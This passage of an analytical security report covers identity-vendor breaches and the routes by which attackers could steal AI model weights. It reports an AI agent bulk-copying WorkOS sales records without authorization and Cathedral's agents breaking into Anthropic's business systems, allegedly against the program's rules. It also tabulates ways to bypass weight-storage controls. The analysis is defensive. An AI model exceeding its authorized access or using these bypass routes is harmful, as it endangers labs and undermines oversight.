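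The second bulletin added that a limited number of support messages contained the email addresses of end users, the people who log in to customers' products. The list includes no passwords, session tokens or signing keys.

The bulletins do not give the number of records the agent copied or the number of customers they concerned. Bot Mutiny cites at least 3,000 companies, but that is WorkOS's whole customer base, not the number of victims. WorkOS has reported entry into its own sales tool and bulk retrieval of records from it, but no entry into any customer's systems.

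In its first bulletin, WorkOS said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed its production services or the application data they hold. Four days later, it said the incident had affected only data in its sales and support systems, and the forensics firm validated this finding. The second statement is more reassuring than the first, although outsiders cannot examine the firm's work.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the other AI companies that use WorkOS do not appear to have commented publicly on the breach. The sales records probably included contacts at some of WorkOS's best-known clients, but no public evidence shows which companies' records the agent copied. Using WorkOS is not enough to count an AI company as a victim of the theft.

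### How the data could help an impersonator

WorkOS warned customers that contact details and knowledge of past conversations can make a fraudulent request look genuine. Antipov considered targeted phishing the main risk. Customers of Okta faced a similar risk in 2023, after an intruder copied the contact details of nearly all of Okta's support users, but the WorkOS records also contained parts of real conversations.

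Someone with the records could pose as WorkOS support, mention a real problem with a customer's login connection and ask an administrator to change a setting or share a credential. The administrator might act quickly because login faults can be urgent. Anthropic warns, for example, that if a customer requires SSO and its certificate expires, nobody in the organization can log in to replace it. The best defence is to contact the supplier through a known address or number before acting, even if the person asking knows details of an earlier conversation.

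This is possible, and no public report describes anyone misusing the data. If the researcher did delete everything, the records from this retrieval pose little danger. However, October 25 is only the date of the first unauthorized access that WorkOS has confirmed, and someone else could have found the tool earlier if it was already open to the internet.

### If an intruder had reached the production service

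WorkOS found that the agent reached only sales and support data. A breach of its production service would have been far more serious.

An intruder who fully controlled the service might be able to tell a product that a customer's employee had logged in when they had not. Like the tokens Storm-0558 forged, this would bypass the customer's MFA and might leave a trace only in the product's own records. In a product like Claude, the intruder might then be able to read an employee's conversations and files, or change a company's settings if they impersonated an administrator.

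A smaller breach might expose only some of the secrets that the service stores. According to WorkOS's outage report *Elevated API Errors* (2025), these include encrypted client key pairs, which software can use to prove its identity. Whether an intruder could forge a login with stolen keys alone would depend on what each key does and what else the product checks.

Such a breach would not automatically give attackers access to a customer's other applications. Claude relies on WorkOS to report who has logged in, but the customer's email and payroll systems normally rely directly on the customer's identity provider. The breach also would not give attackers access to a lab's internal systems, unless the lab's staff used WorkOS to log in to product accounts connected to internal code or data.

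Past outages give some idea of how heavily products depend on WorkOS. On October 10, 2025, errors at the company caused up to 28% of login requests to AuthKit, its complete login system, to fail. The failure rate peaked at 55% for customers that also used AuthKit to manage sessions. Only 0.18% of requests to its separate SSO service failed. After another outage caused widespread errors ten days later, WorkOS promised to run standby copies of its services in other regions by the end of March 2026, though these would not stop an intruder who held valid keys.

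If a lab had to cut off WorkOS, it would need another way for customers to log in. Anthropic already has one, because a customer can disconnect SSO and have its users log in through emailed links. The customer's MFA would then protect its users' Claude accounts only indirectly, by protecting their mailboxes.

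## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below groups the cases by the four places where trust can fail. It counts customers who were exposed separately from customers whose systems attackers entered. Time to detection is the time from the first known access until someone noticed a problem, often long before anyone understood it.

| Case | Where trust failed | Customers exposed | Customers entered | Time to detection | Who noticed first | What limited the damage |
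|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, 2022 | Vendor's supporting systems | Up to 366 | 2 | 4 days; about 2 months for the full extent | Okta | Narrow permissions in the support tool |
| Okta, 2023 | Vendor's supporting systems | Up to 134 | 5 | 1 day; 18 days to find the source | 1Password, a customer | Customers' own alerts and settings |
| WorkOS, 2026 | Vendor's supporting systems | None known; sales and support records only | None known | 5 days | A WorkOS employee | The tool held no passwords, session tokens or signing keys |
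| Stolen Microsoft key, 2023 | Vendor's core | Essentially every Exchange Online customer | 22 organizations | About a month | US State Department, a customer | The group's own choice of targets |
| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | Vendor's core | Nearly every tenant | None known | Unknown | An outside researcher | Microsoft fixed it before any known misuse |
| ConnectWise, 2026 | Third-party application | Total unknown; intruder tried more than 2,250 tenants | At least 173 | Within about 2 days | Unclear | ConnectWise cut off the application |
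| Cloudflare, November 2023 | One customer's own accounts | 1, Cloudflare itself | 1 | 9 days | Cloudflare | Separate networks and hardware keys |
| Microsoft email, 2023–24 | One customer's own accounts, here Microsoft's | Unknown | 1 known | 6 to 7 weeks | Microsoft | Customers' tenants were separate from Microsoft's own |
| Phone campaigns, 2026 | One customer's own accounts, at many companies | Unknown; more than 100 targeted in January | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Each call captures one account |

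Some of the rows are connected. In 2023, attackers used Okta to get into five of its customers' systems, including Cloudflare's. The intruder who got into Cloudflare's systems in November used credentials leaked in the Okta attack.

### Recurring causes

Five of the nine cases involved something old that its owner had neglected: Cloudflare's four credentials, Microsoft's test account and application, WorkOS's sales tool, the 2016 signing key, and the outdated interface that accepted Mollema's tokens. Not all of these had been forgotten, since Microsoft knew about the key and had put off retiring it.

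In three of the five cases (the signing key, Microsoft's test account and WorkOS's sales tool), the company already had a better rule but had not applied it to the old system. A company's current security policy is therefore a poor guide to its risk unless it also lists the systems it does not yet cover.

Customers can lose track of old products too. *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026) describes a service provider whose technology chief remembered using SkyKick, the earlier name of ConnectWise's backup product, on a couple of past projects. His team needed several hours to confirm that the breach had not affected the company or its clients. That was quick, but a provider with poorer records could easily have missed a client.

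Credentials that worked without a second factor also appear in five cases: Okta's support service account in 2023, Microsoft's test account, Cloudflare's leaked credentials, ConnectWise's application credential and the developer credential at WorkOS. Microsoft could have turned on MFA for its test account. The other credentials were for software, so a rule requiring MFA for every employee would not have covered them. Limits on where each credential worked and what it could do would have helped more.

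MFA did not stop the intruders in the other four cases. Lapsus$ used a computer on which the engineer had already completed it, callers guide employees through it, and forged tokens bypass it. No published account of these cases describes an intruder breaking the cryptography of a hardware key or passkey, although intruders had little reason to try while easier routes were available.

Support and sales tools were the weak point at Okta twice and at WorkOS. Microsoft's mailboxes were a similar weak point because customers had sent passwords to them. These tools gather many customers' information in one place, and companies have tended to protect them less carefully than the product itself. But they don't have to be weak. Okta (2022), for example, had built its SuperUser tool without "god-like access".

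### Who noticed first

Outsiders noticed the problem first in three cases. 1Password spotted the 2023 Okta breach, the State Department spotted the intrusion that used the stolen key, and Mollema found the Entra ID flaw. Okta in 2022, Cloudflare, Microsoft in the breach of its own email, and WorkOS all found the problem themselves. Vendors often learn of a breach from their customers, but in this group they found it themselves about as often.

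At ConnectWise, the order of events is unclear. Burke (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO Sees ‘Light At End Of Tunnel’*, says the company began investigating five days before October 19, which would be October 14. McCallion dates the detection to October 16, when Huntress was already confirming break-ins. Time zones may explain part of the difference, because the earliest known misuse, at 03:44 UTC on October 15, occurred when it was still October 14 in the eastern United States.

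Who noticed an intrusion seems to depend on where the intruder left traces. In all four exceptions, the intruder did something unusual in the company's own accounts or tools, where its staff could see it. The stolen Okta sessions and the forged Microsoft tokens instead left their clearest traces in customers' tenants and mailboxes. A vendor may be unable to see into these, as ConnectWise was, so some attacks will go unnoticed unless customers keep and read their own logs.

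In both Okta breaches, an early warning did not lead to an early diagnosis. Such delays may matter more as attackers automate. ConnectWise's technology chief, David Raissipour, told Kovar that people reviewing logs can no longer keep up with AI-powered attacks. The WorkOS case supports this, since an employee noticed the agent only after it had finished copying records. But the main run of sign-ins at ConnectWise lasted more than two hours, long enough for an automatic block to interrupt it and perhaps for an alert employee to do so.

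### How far each kind of failure reaches

The two support-desk breaches at Okta put many customers at risk, but the intruders got into only 2 of 366 in 2022 (about 0.5%) and 5 of 134 in 2023 (about 4%). They could use only the access that the support tool allowed, or the tokens in customers' files that still worked.

The stolen Microsoft key had no comparable limit, and Storm-0558 apparently chose to stop at 22 organizations. A less patient group could have entered far more before Microsoft invalidated the key, so the small number of victims reflects the group's choices more than the danger of the key.

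ConnectWise's credential exposed fewer organizations than the key, but the intruder entered more of them because a script tried one tenant after another. Huntress told Burke that it had seen sign-in activity in more than 1,000 tenants and that more than 300 attempts appeared to succeed. It cautioned that some of those tenants did not have the application, so an apparently successful attempt did not always give the intruder access. The confirmed figure of 173 is safer but is probably a minimum. If the tenants Huntress saw were typical of the 2,250 that Microsoft counted, the intruder entered between 400 and 700. This estimate is rough because Huntress's customers may differ from the rest.

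Other trusted applications carry the same risk. In August 2025, an intruder compromised Salesloft, whose Drift application connects to customers' Salesforce systems. Workday, which used Drift, learned of a problem on August 23, disconnected the application and invalidated its tokens. Salesloft confirmed the compromise three days later.

Phone phishers target one company at a time. The number of companies affected can still become large if enough people make calls, but each company can protect itself without waiting for a vendor.

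The table counts organizations, so it can obscure differences in how badly each was harmed. Microsoft (2026) described an attack, separate from the phone campaigns, by a group it calls Storm-2949. The attack began with a targeted identity compromise at one organization. The group then stole data from its Microsoft 365 applications, its file storage and the cloud systems that ran its main applications. That was probably worse for the victim than a brief sign-in by ConnectWise's intruder, though it would add only one to the count.

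### What disclosed cases leave out

All these cases are public because someone had a reason to reveal them. Lapsus$ itself revealed Okta's first breach (The Hacker News, 2022), but spies rarely publicize their breaches. A group that quietly used a stolen credential against customers who kept few logs might never appear in a table like this one.

Victims that are good at detecting intrusions are therefore over-represented among these cases. They include the three security companies that attackers are known to have entered through Okta in 2023, and the State Department, which had a more expensive Microsoft log.

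Dustin Bolander, who runs a company that manages Microsoft 365 tenants, told Burke he believes that Storm-0940 is still inside many of ConnectWise's customers and that nobody will ever know how many it breached. Bolander has a commercial interest in that view, but it is plausible because credentials the intruder added can remain after the backup product is removed.

This bias affects the columns differently. The numbers entered are minimums. The detection times are probably too short, because an intrusion that nobody has found has no detection time. The column for who noticed first could be skewed either way, because the table omits both breaches that nobody detected and breaches that a vendor caught early and never announced.

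The companies involved also supplied most of the facts, and their first figures were often wrong. Okta sharply lowered its count for the 2022 breach, but its revision in 2023 showed that year's breach was larger than it had first reported, according to Krebs on Security (2023). Readers therefore can't correct the figures by assuming that companies always understate them.

Companies can also describe the same breach differently. The Record's *Okta defends 2-week gap in response to identity token theft* reported Okta's defence of its 2023 investigation. Cloudflare had already criticised Okta in a post, quoted on the blog Barnes Tech, that urged it to act immediately on any report of compromise and said the intruder had access to the support system until at least October 18. Okta says it disabled the account on October 17. Cloudflare may have inferred its date from the October 18 attack on its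 own tenant, which the intruder could have carried out after losing access to Okta's system.

The last column of the table is the least reliable, because companies such as Cloudflare and BeyondTrust sell some of the controls they credit with stopping intruders. An intruder may also have stopped for reasons unrelated to the controls.

The cases also lack a comparison group. Microsoft has removed millions of unused tenants and applications, nearly all with no known connection to a breach. The chance that any one forgotten account will let an intruder in must be very small. The cases show that one can be enough for a breach, but not how much a company reduces its risk by removing a thousand.

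### Which conclusions survive

The conclusions about reach are the strongest, because they follow from how the systems work and don't depend on which victims came forward. The finding that far more organizations were exposed than entered is also secure for the stolen Microsoft key, since Storm-0558 would otherwise have had to enter an enormous number of others unnoticed. It is less certain for ConnectWise, where the true number of tenants entered could be several times the confirmed number. In Okta's 2023 breach, even a few missed victims would considerably change the proportion of exposed organizations that were entered.

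Nine cases are too few to rank the recurring causes, but each is worth fixing because it has let an intruder in at least once. Customers still have reason to keep their own logs, because that reason depends on where traces of an intrusion appear, not on how often customers spot them first.

The table can't show how long a typical breach lasts, whether Okta and Microsoft are less secure than smaller vendors, or whether these breaches are becoming more common. Okta and Microsoft account for five of the nine rows, but they also have many customers, attract capable attackers and face more scrutiny when something goes wrong. Three rows are from 2026, but one covers many separate break-ins and another began with a researcher's test.

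## How far shared identity vendors concentrate risk for AI labs

In June 2024, OpenAI disclosed that its research systems relied on Microsoft's Entra ID to check logins. Those systems held unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. If several AI labs share an identity vendor, one failure there could expose all of them at once. But it is hard to tell which labs share a vendor, and an intruder who gets past the login must still overcome several obstacles to reach the weights.

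### What the labs have disclosed about staff logins

OpenAI is the best-documented case. Its *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) said the company had built its "identity foundation" on Entra ID and ran its research systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Entra ID flagged unusual logins and could require further proof of identity when a new session looked risky. OpenAI had also built its own service, AccessManager, which sent each access request to the people authorized to approve it. Opening storage that contained model weights required approval from more than one person, and the permission expired unless renewed.

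OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists encryption, MFA, approval by several people and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights, but names no identity vendor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) doesn't mention Entra ID either. The 2024 page shows only what OpenAI used then, but OpenAI may well still use Entra ID, since replacing an identity provider is a lot of work and a security team has good reason not to disclose its suppliers.

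OpenAI's staff also log in with hardware keys, according to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*. Yubico makes the keys, so the statement is partly an advertisement. It also doesn't show which identity provider OpenAI uses, because the same key can work with many of them. Another supplier, Ory, says in *Fortifying the Front Line* that OpenAI relies on its software for logins "at an immense global scale". Ory is describing the hundreds of millions of people who use OpenAI's products, so its statement, like the help pages that mention WorkOS, doesn't show how OpenAI's employees log in.

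Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* refers to more than 100 security controls protecting its model weights, including a requirement that two people approve access to them. It is harder to establish which identity provider Anthropic's employees use.

Google redesigned its own identity system after the Operation Aurora espionage campaign, so Google DeepMind's staff probably use that system rather than an outside vendor's. Meta and xAI could be using Okta, Microsoft, their own software or a mixture, and it would be wrong to count either as sharing a vendor with OpenAI without evidence.

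The number of large labs behind any one vendor is therefore uncertain. It could be one, and it could be most of them.

### Five labs and a 2% chance

To see what sharing a vendor would change, suppose that each identity vendor has a 2% chance per year of being breached, and that a breach lets the intruder into every lab that uses the vendor. The 2% is an invented figure, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

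If five labs use five different vendors, and the breaches are independent, the chance that all five escape in a given year is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. The chance that an intruder gets into at least one lab is the remaining 9.6%. The chance that intruders get into all five is 0.02⁵, or about 1 in 300 million.

If all five labs use the same vendor, a breach of that vendor exposes all of them, and otherwise none are exposed through it. The chance that at least one lab is exposed in a given year and the chance that all five are exposed are therefore both 2%.

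Sharing a vendor therefore makes it much less likely that at least one lab suffers a loss, but much more likely that all of them do. The average number of labs entered per year is 0.1 in both arrangements.

This assumes that the shared vendor is no more likely to be breached than any of the five separate ones. If it attracts more attacks, the chance of losing at least one lab is still lower than with five separate vendors until the shared vendor's risk reaches 9.6%, nearly five times the original 2%. The average number of labs entered, however, is higher with sharing as soon as the vendor's risk exceeds 2%, and the chance of losing all five labs is higher at any realistic level of risk.

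The most important measure depends on what the intruder wants. A government that wants a frontier AI model may need to steal only one, since a second model of similar ability would add less. The chance of at least one loss is therefore probably the most important measure for the theft of weights, and sharing a vendor looks surprisingly good by that measure. Total loss matters more if the intruder wants to collect every lab's unpublished research. It also matters for recovery, because five labs might have to shut off staff logins in the same week and compete for the same few investigators.

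### Where the calculation breaks down

Each assumption behind these figures is doubtful, and some affect them more than others. The table shows how the figures change when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

| Assumption | At least one lab entered, five vendors | At least one lab entered, one vendor | All five entered, five vendors | All five entered, one vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
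| Original example | 9.6% | 2% | About 1 in 300 million | 2% |
| A breach opens any given lab only one time in ten | 1.0% | 0.8% | Practically zero | 1 in 5 million |
| A common weakness has a 0.2% chance of opening all five vendors | 8.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| The shared vendor's risk rises to 5% | 9.6% | 5% | About 1 in 300 million | 5% |
| The separate vendors are weaker, at 3% each | 14.1% | 2% | About 1 in 40 million | 2% |

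The least realistic assumption is that a breach gives the intruder access to every customer. In Okta's 2023 breach, the intruder hijacked sessions at five customers out of more than 18,800. If a breach has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing each lab, independently of the others, the two arrangements come out almost the same on the first measure. An increase in the shared vendor's breach risk from 2% to about 2.4% would then cancel its advantage. The shared vendor did better in the original example only because one breach hit all five labs at once, and a breach rarely hits several labs when each has a one-in-ten chance of being exposed.

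A failure in the vendor's core is closer to the original example. The Entra ID flaw Mollema disclosed in 2025 exposed nearly every tenant, presumably including any lab that had an ordinary tenant at the time. Forged logins are therefore the main reason to worry about a shared vendor, and support desk breaches are a much weaker one. Still, a support desk breach may be more dangerous to a lab than an average across all customers suggests, because the intruder at Okta seems to have picked valuable targets.

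The estimate that five vendors would almost never fail together depends heavily on the assumption that they fail independently. Separate vendors may use the same cloud, open-source code or signature algorithm, and one attacker can target several of them at once, as the user of ARTEX did in October 2026 with login systems built on Okta, Entra ID and Cognito. Even a 0.2% yearly chance of a failure common to all five vendors raises the chance of total loss from 1 in 300 million to 1 in 500, so the estimate deserves little confidence. The chance of at least one loss hardly changes.

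It is also unclear how many more attacks a vendor would draw by serving several labs. Attackers would gain more from a breach that gave them access to five labs than from one that gave them access to a single lab. But Microsoft and Okta already serve governments, banks and security companies, so a few AI labs may give attackers little extra reason to target them. If a small vendor specialized in AI labs, those labs would be the main reason to attack it, and it would probably have fewer people to defend itself.

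The 2% figure isn't based on evidence. Okta's support desk was breached twice in two years, so 2% is far too low for a breach of any kind at a large vendor, though it may be far too high for a breach that reaches one particular lab. The calculation shows whether each change raises or lowers the risk, but it can't estimate the risk to a real lab.

### From a vendor breach to stolen weights

Getting into a lab is also far from enough to steal its weights. A breach at an identity vendor leads to that theft only if several conditions hold, and a lab can try to prevent each of them.

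| Condition | Control that breaks it | How an intruder might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder gets a session that works | Hardware keys, short sessions, and tokens tied to one device | Run malware on the employee's own computer, or forge the login |
| Nothing checks the intruder's device | Access only from devices the lab manages | Use a programming interface that the rule doesn't cover |
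| The weight storage trusts the same login | A separate login for the weights | Use a password reset that goes through the ordinary login |
| One person can open the storage | Approval by a second person | Control two accounts, or persuade a careless approver |
| Nobody blocks or notices a large transfer | Limits on where data can go and how fast | Use a permitted destination, or copy slowly |

Hardware keys and device checks work best against stolen passwords and copied tokens. A lab that checks devices only when people log in through a browser would leave the same gap that the intruder who breached Okta found at BeyondTrust. Anthropic also lets only approved software run on its devices, which should stop much of the malware that copies tokens.

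OpenAI's 2024 design for protecting model weights depended partly on the company's ordinary login system. OpenAI allowed access to the storage only through a private connection and required approval from several people, but it also relied on Azure to check the identity of whoever requested access. An intruder who could forge Entra ID logins might therefore have passed the identity check without stealing anything from an employee.

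A forged login could also weaken the approval step. Suppose a researcher asks for access to the weights, two colleagues approve, and all three log in through the same identity provider. An intruder who can forge a login for one of them can probably do so for all three. OpenAI has not published enough about AccessManager to show whether this attack would have worked there. The usual fix is to have each approver sign the request with a hardware key and have the weight storage system check the signatures itself, so that a failure at the identity provider is not enough to produce an approval.

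Multiplying the probabilities of the five conditions can mislead because the conditions may not be independent. If they were, and each held half the time, about 3% of vendor breaches would end in stolen weights. But an intruder with administrator rights in the lab's tenant might remove several obstacles at once by relaxing the device rule, joining the group of approvers and turning off an alert, so the real chance could be much higher. It could also be much lower if the weights sit behind a login and approvals that the tenant's administrators can't change.

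Simulated attacks are a good way to find such shortcuts. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reported that SpecterOps was continuously testing OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. Andy Robbins had already studied Midnight Blizzard's path through Microsoft's tenant while at SpecterOps.

#### Getting the file out

The last condition is unusual because it depends on the size of what is stolen. The weights of a large model take up far more storage than a password. If they take up one terabyte, an intruder could copy them in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about 93 days at one megabit per second.

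Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its weights, and called its first version of these limits "preliminary". OpenAI's 2024 page said its research systems could send data only to internet addresses that OpenAI had approved in advance. Each control addresses a weakness in the other. A thief might find an approved destination that also accepts uploads from strangers, such as a popular storage service, but a rate limit would still apply. Staying under the rate limit might avoid that control, but the thief would then have to keep sending data to an approved destination for months.

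In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security on its research systems again, mainly to contain its own models. It did so after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a new model might be exceptionally good at hacking. OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them. These changes should also hinder a human thief, who would have to cross the same boundaries to get in. OpenAI said it designed the network controls so that one compromised program or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

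#### Routes that avoid the staff login

An intruder may not need an employee's login. Programs constantly load weights to train models and answer customers' questions, using service accounts or other credentials. OpenAI restricted who could run the automated systems that build and install its research software, because these systems also hold secrets. Several people must approve any change to the software it deploys.

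In May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of software packages from TanStack, a widely used open-source library, according to Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices, and the attacker took a limited set of credentials from some internal code repositories. OpenAI says in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* that it was partway through introducing new protections after an earlier attack, and that the two devices did not yet have them.

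Someone can also use a powerful model without taking its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an API key for its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The access stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took any weights. Revoking the key ends this kind of misuse, whereas a thief who has copied the weights can keep running the model indefinitely.

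### Which attackers the labs plan for

A control that stops a criminal may not stop a government. In 2024, RAND, a US research organization, set out five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers a lab could probably stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops most professionals who attack opportunistically or with moderate effort.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
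- Level 4 stops most routine operations by the most capable state hackers.
- Level 5 stops most of the operations to which those states give top priority.

The criminals who phone employees and capture their SSO accounts belong around level 3. Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard work for states, but an attack can require much less skill than the group behind it has. A lab at level 2 or 3 should withstand the password guessing that got Midnight Blizzard into Microsoft, but forged tokens like Storm-0558's are much harder to stop.

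Under its own scheme, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 standard in May 2025 and described its security measures as protection against non-state attackers. The policy behind the standard, as quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, was a little broader. It covered criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques, but excluded sophisticated insiders and those working under a state's control. A published standard does not prove that a lab meets it, and the post argues that Anthropic probably fell short of even this one.

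The ASL-3 standard should arguably cover Storm-0940's sweep through ConnectWise's customers, because it was so broad. The standard probably doesn't cover the attack by Storm-0558, which chose its targets and combined a stolen key with an unknown flaw. ASL-3 was therefore least designed to withstand the kind of failure at a shared vendor that would do the most damage.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic now requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry extend this to everyone, including the chief executive, with RAND's level 4 as the benchmark. Such protection is also one of the better defences against a failure at an identity vendor, because if no single person can take the model weights, an intruder who captures one person's account can't take them either, even if the account belongs to the chief executive.

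However, a recommendation to the industry is weaker than a promise, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, puts its industry recommendations and the company's own safety roadmap in separate chapters. The roadmap lists many planned improvements to protect Anthropic's weights and training from attackers, and the company aims to complete "a strong majority" of them. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 lists its protections without tying them to one of RAND's levels, so outsiders can't easily compare the two companies.

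Level 5 may be out of reach for any company acting alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, cites RAND's view that robust protection against state attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. A lab's choice of identity vendor can remove one of the easier routes for attackers, but it can't provide that level of protection.

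### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, got into some of Anthropic's internal business systems. Four former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. Cathedral tested Anthropic under a program that lets outside researchers look for weaknesses and report them (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

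Cathedral said that within 12 hours its agents found a way into Anthropic through business software the company buys from other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Nobody has publicly named the software or its suppliers, so there is no basis for counting this as a breach of an identity vendor.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. It said these systems held some business contacts at customers and partners and basic user account records, and that Cathedral had not reached customers' messages to Claude, Claude's replies, source code or model weights. The fullest version of Anthropic's account is in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of Washington Post reporting.

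The companies disagree about how serious this was. In its draft report, Cathedral called the findings a wake-up call for American companies and argued that weak points in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organizations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the program's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

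Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it stands to gain from the incident. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that investors had already valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the incident. Still, their accounts agree on the main facts: the agents got into business systems through outside software, and Anthropic has since closed the route.

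The accounts may not even conflict on timing. Anthropic said Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours could cover only the successful attempt through the suppliers' products. If so, the "under 12 hours" in the headlines is accurate for the weakest route but is weak evidence of how long it would take to breach the rest of the company.

Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though every company struggles with the risk from connected applications. That seems fair. Anthropic detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and cut off access the same day. It also disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

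The incident is limited evidence that Anthropic keeps its weights separate from its business systems. The agents got into the business systems but not the weights, but Cathedral was working under rules and says it held back, so its agents may never have tried to get from one to the other. A spy would have tried, and might have started with the Slack messages and IT records. In 2023, Cloudflare's separate networks held against someone who was trying to cross between them, which is a stronger test than Anthropic's systems are known to have faced here.

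Identity vendors are only one of several routes into a lab. Cathedral's agents came in through business software, the TanStack attacker through a package that programmers install, and the contractors through an API key. None of these three incidents is known to have begun with a breach at a shared identity vendor, and changing identity providers alone would have left a lab exposed to all of them.

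### Three ways to arrange the logins

A lab can rent its login system from a large vendor, run its own, keep a separate one for its model weights, or combine these approaches.

A large vendor can watch for attacks at all hours and fix a fault for every customer at once, as Microsoft did after Mollema's report. The main objection to relying on one is that a lab can't control a failure in the vendor's core systems. The lab can limit the damage by keeping its own logs, checking devices and blocking vendor support staff from changing the lab's settings without permission, but none of these measures reliably stops a forged login.

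Self-hosting, which Cloudflare chose in 2024, avoids the vendor's weaknesses, but the lab must then guard its own token-signing keys, fix flaws quickly and staff the system day and night. Keys kept in-house can still be stolen. The SolarWinds attackers took signing keys from victims' own servers and used them to forge logins.

Self-hosting replaces the vendor's risk with the lab's own. If five labs each ran a login system with a 4% yearly chance of a breach, the chance of at least one being breached in a year would be 18.5%, almost twice the figure for five separate outside vendors at 2% each. Compared with sharing one vendor, the labs would be less likely to all be breached in the same year, but breaches of single labs would be more frequent. Installing the same login software might undo some of that reduction, because the labs would share its flaws.

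A lab can protect its most valuable target, the model weights, with a separate login. Employees would use the ordinary system for email, chat and most of their work, and a small number would have a second account, on different software and with a different hardware key, for the storage that holds the weights. If the ordinary vendor had a 2% yearly chance of a breach, and the intruder could then get through the separate system one time in twenty, the chance of an intruder reaching the storage by this route would be 0.1% a year. As before, the figures are invented, and they hold only if the two systems really are separate. The systems are not separate if the help desk can reset the second account after checking someone's ordinary login, or if the same administrators control both.

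Researchers may object that a second login slows them down. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that researchers needed enough access to be productive and that exceptions were sometimes vital. But exceptions tend to leave old permissions in place. The objection is weaker if most researchers use models through an interface that doesn't give them the weights. Very few people should then need to copy the weights, and the second login would mainly inconvenience those few. OpenAI says it restricts and monitors interfaces of this kind and limits the rate of requests to them.

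A second system also creates more accounts that someone could forget, and several of the intrusions since 2022 began with forgotten accounts. But a small list of accounts is easier to review, and a lab could make every permission expire by default, as AccessManager did for sensitive resources.

Most labs would probably do best with a large vendor for ordinary work and a small separate system for the weights, with approvals that do not depend on the vendor. This keeps the vendor's advantages where the lab needs them most and removes the vendor from the most direct route to the weights. Self-hosting everything makes more sense for a company the size of Google, which already runs an identity system for its own products.

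Even this arrangement leaves much of a lab's value protected only by the ordinary login. OpenAI's 2024 page listed both weights and "algorithmic secrets", the unpublished methods for building better models, among the things it had to protect. Hundreds of employees discuss those methods in chats, documents and code every day, so a lab can't require two approvals and a slow connection to reach them. A competitor that learned the methods could use them in its own models, and an intruder can send one out in a single message.
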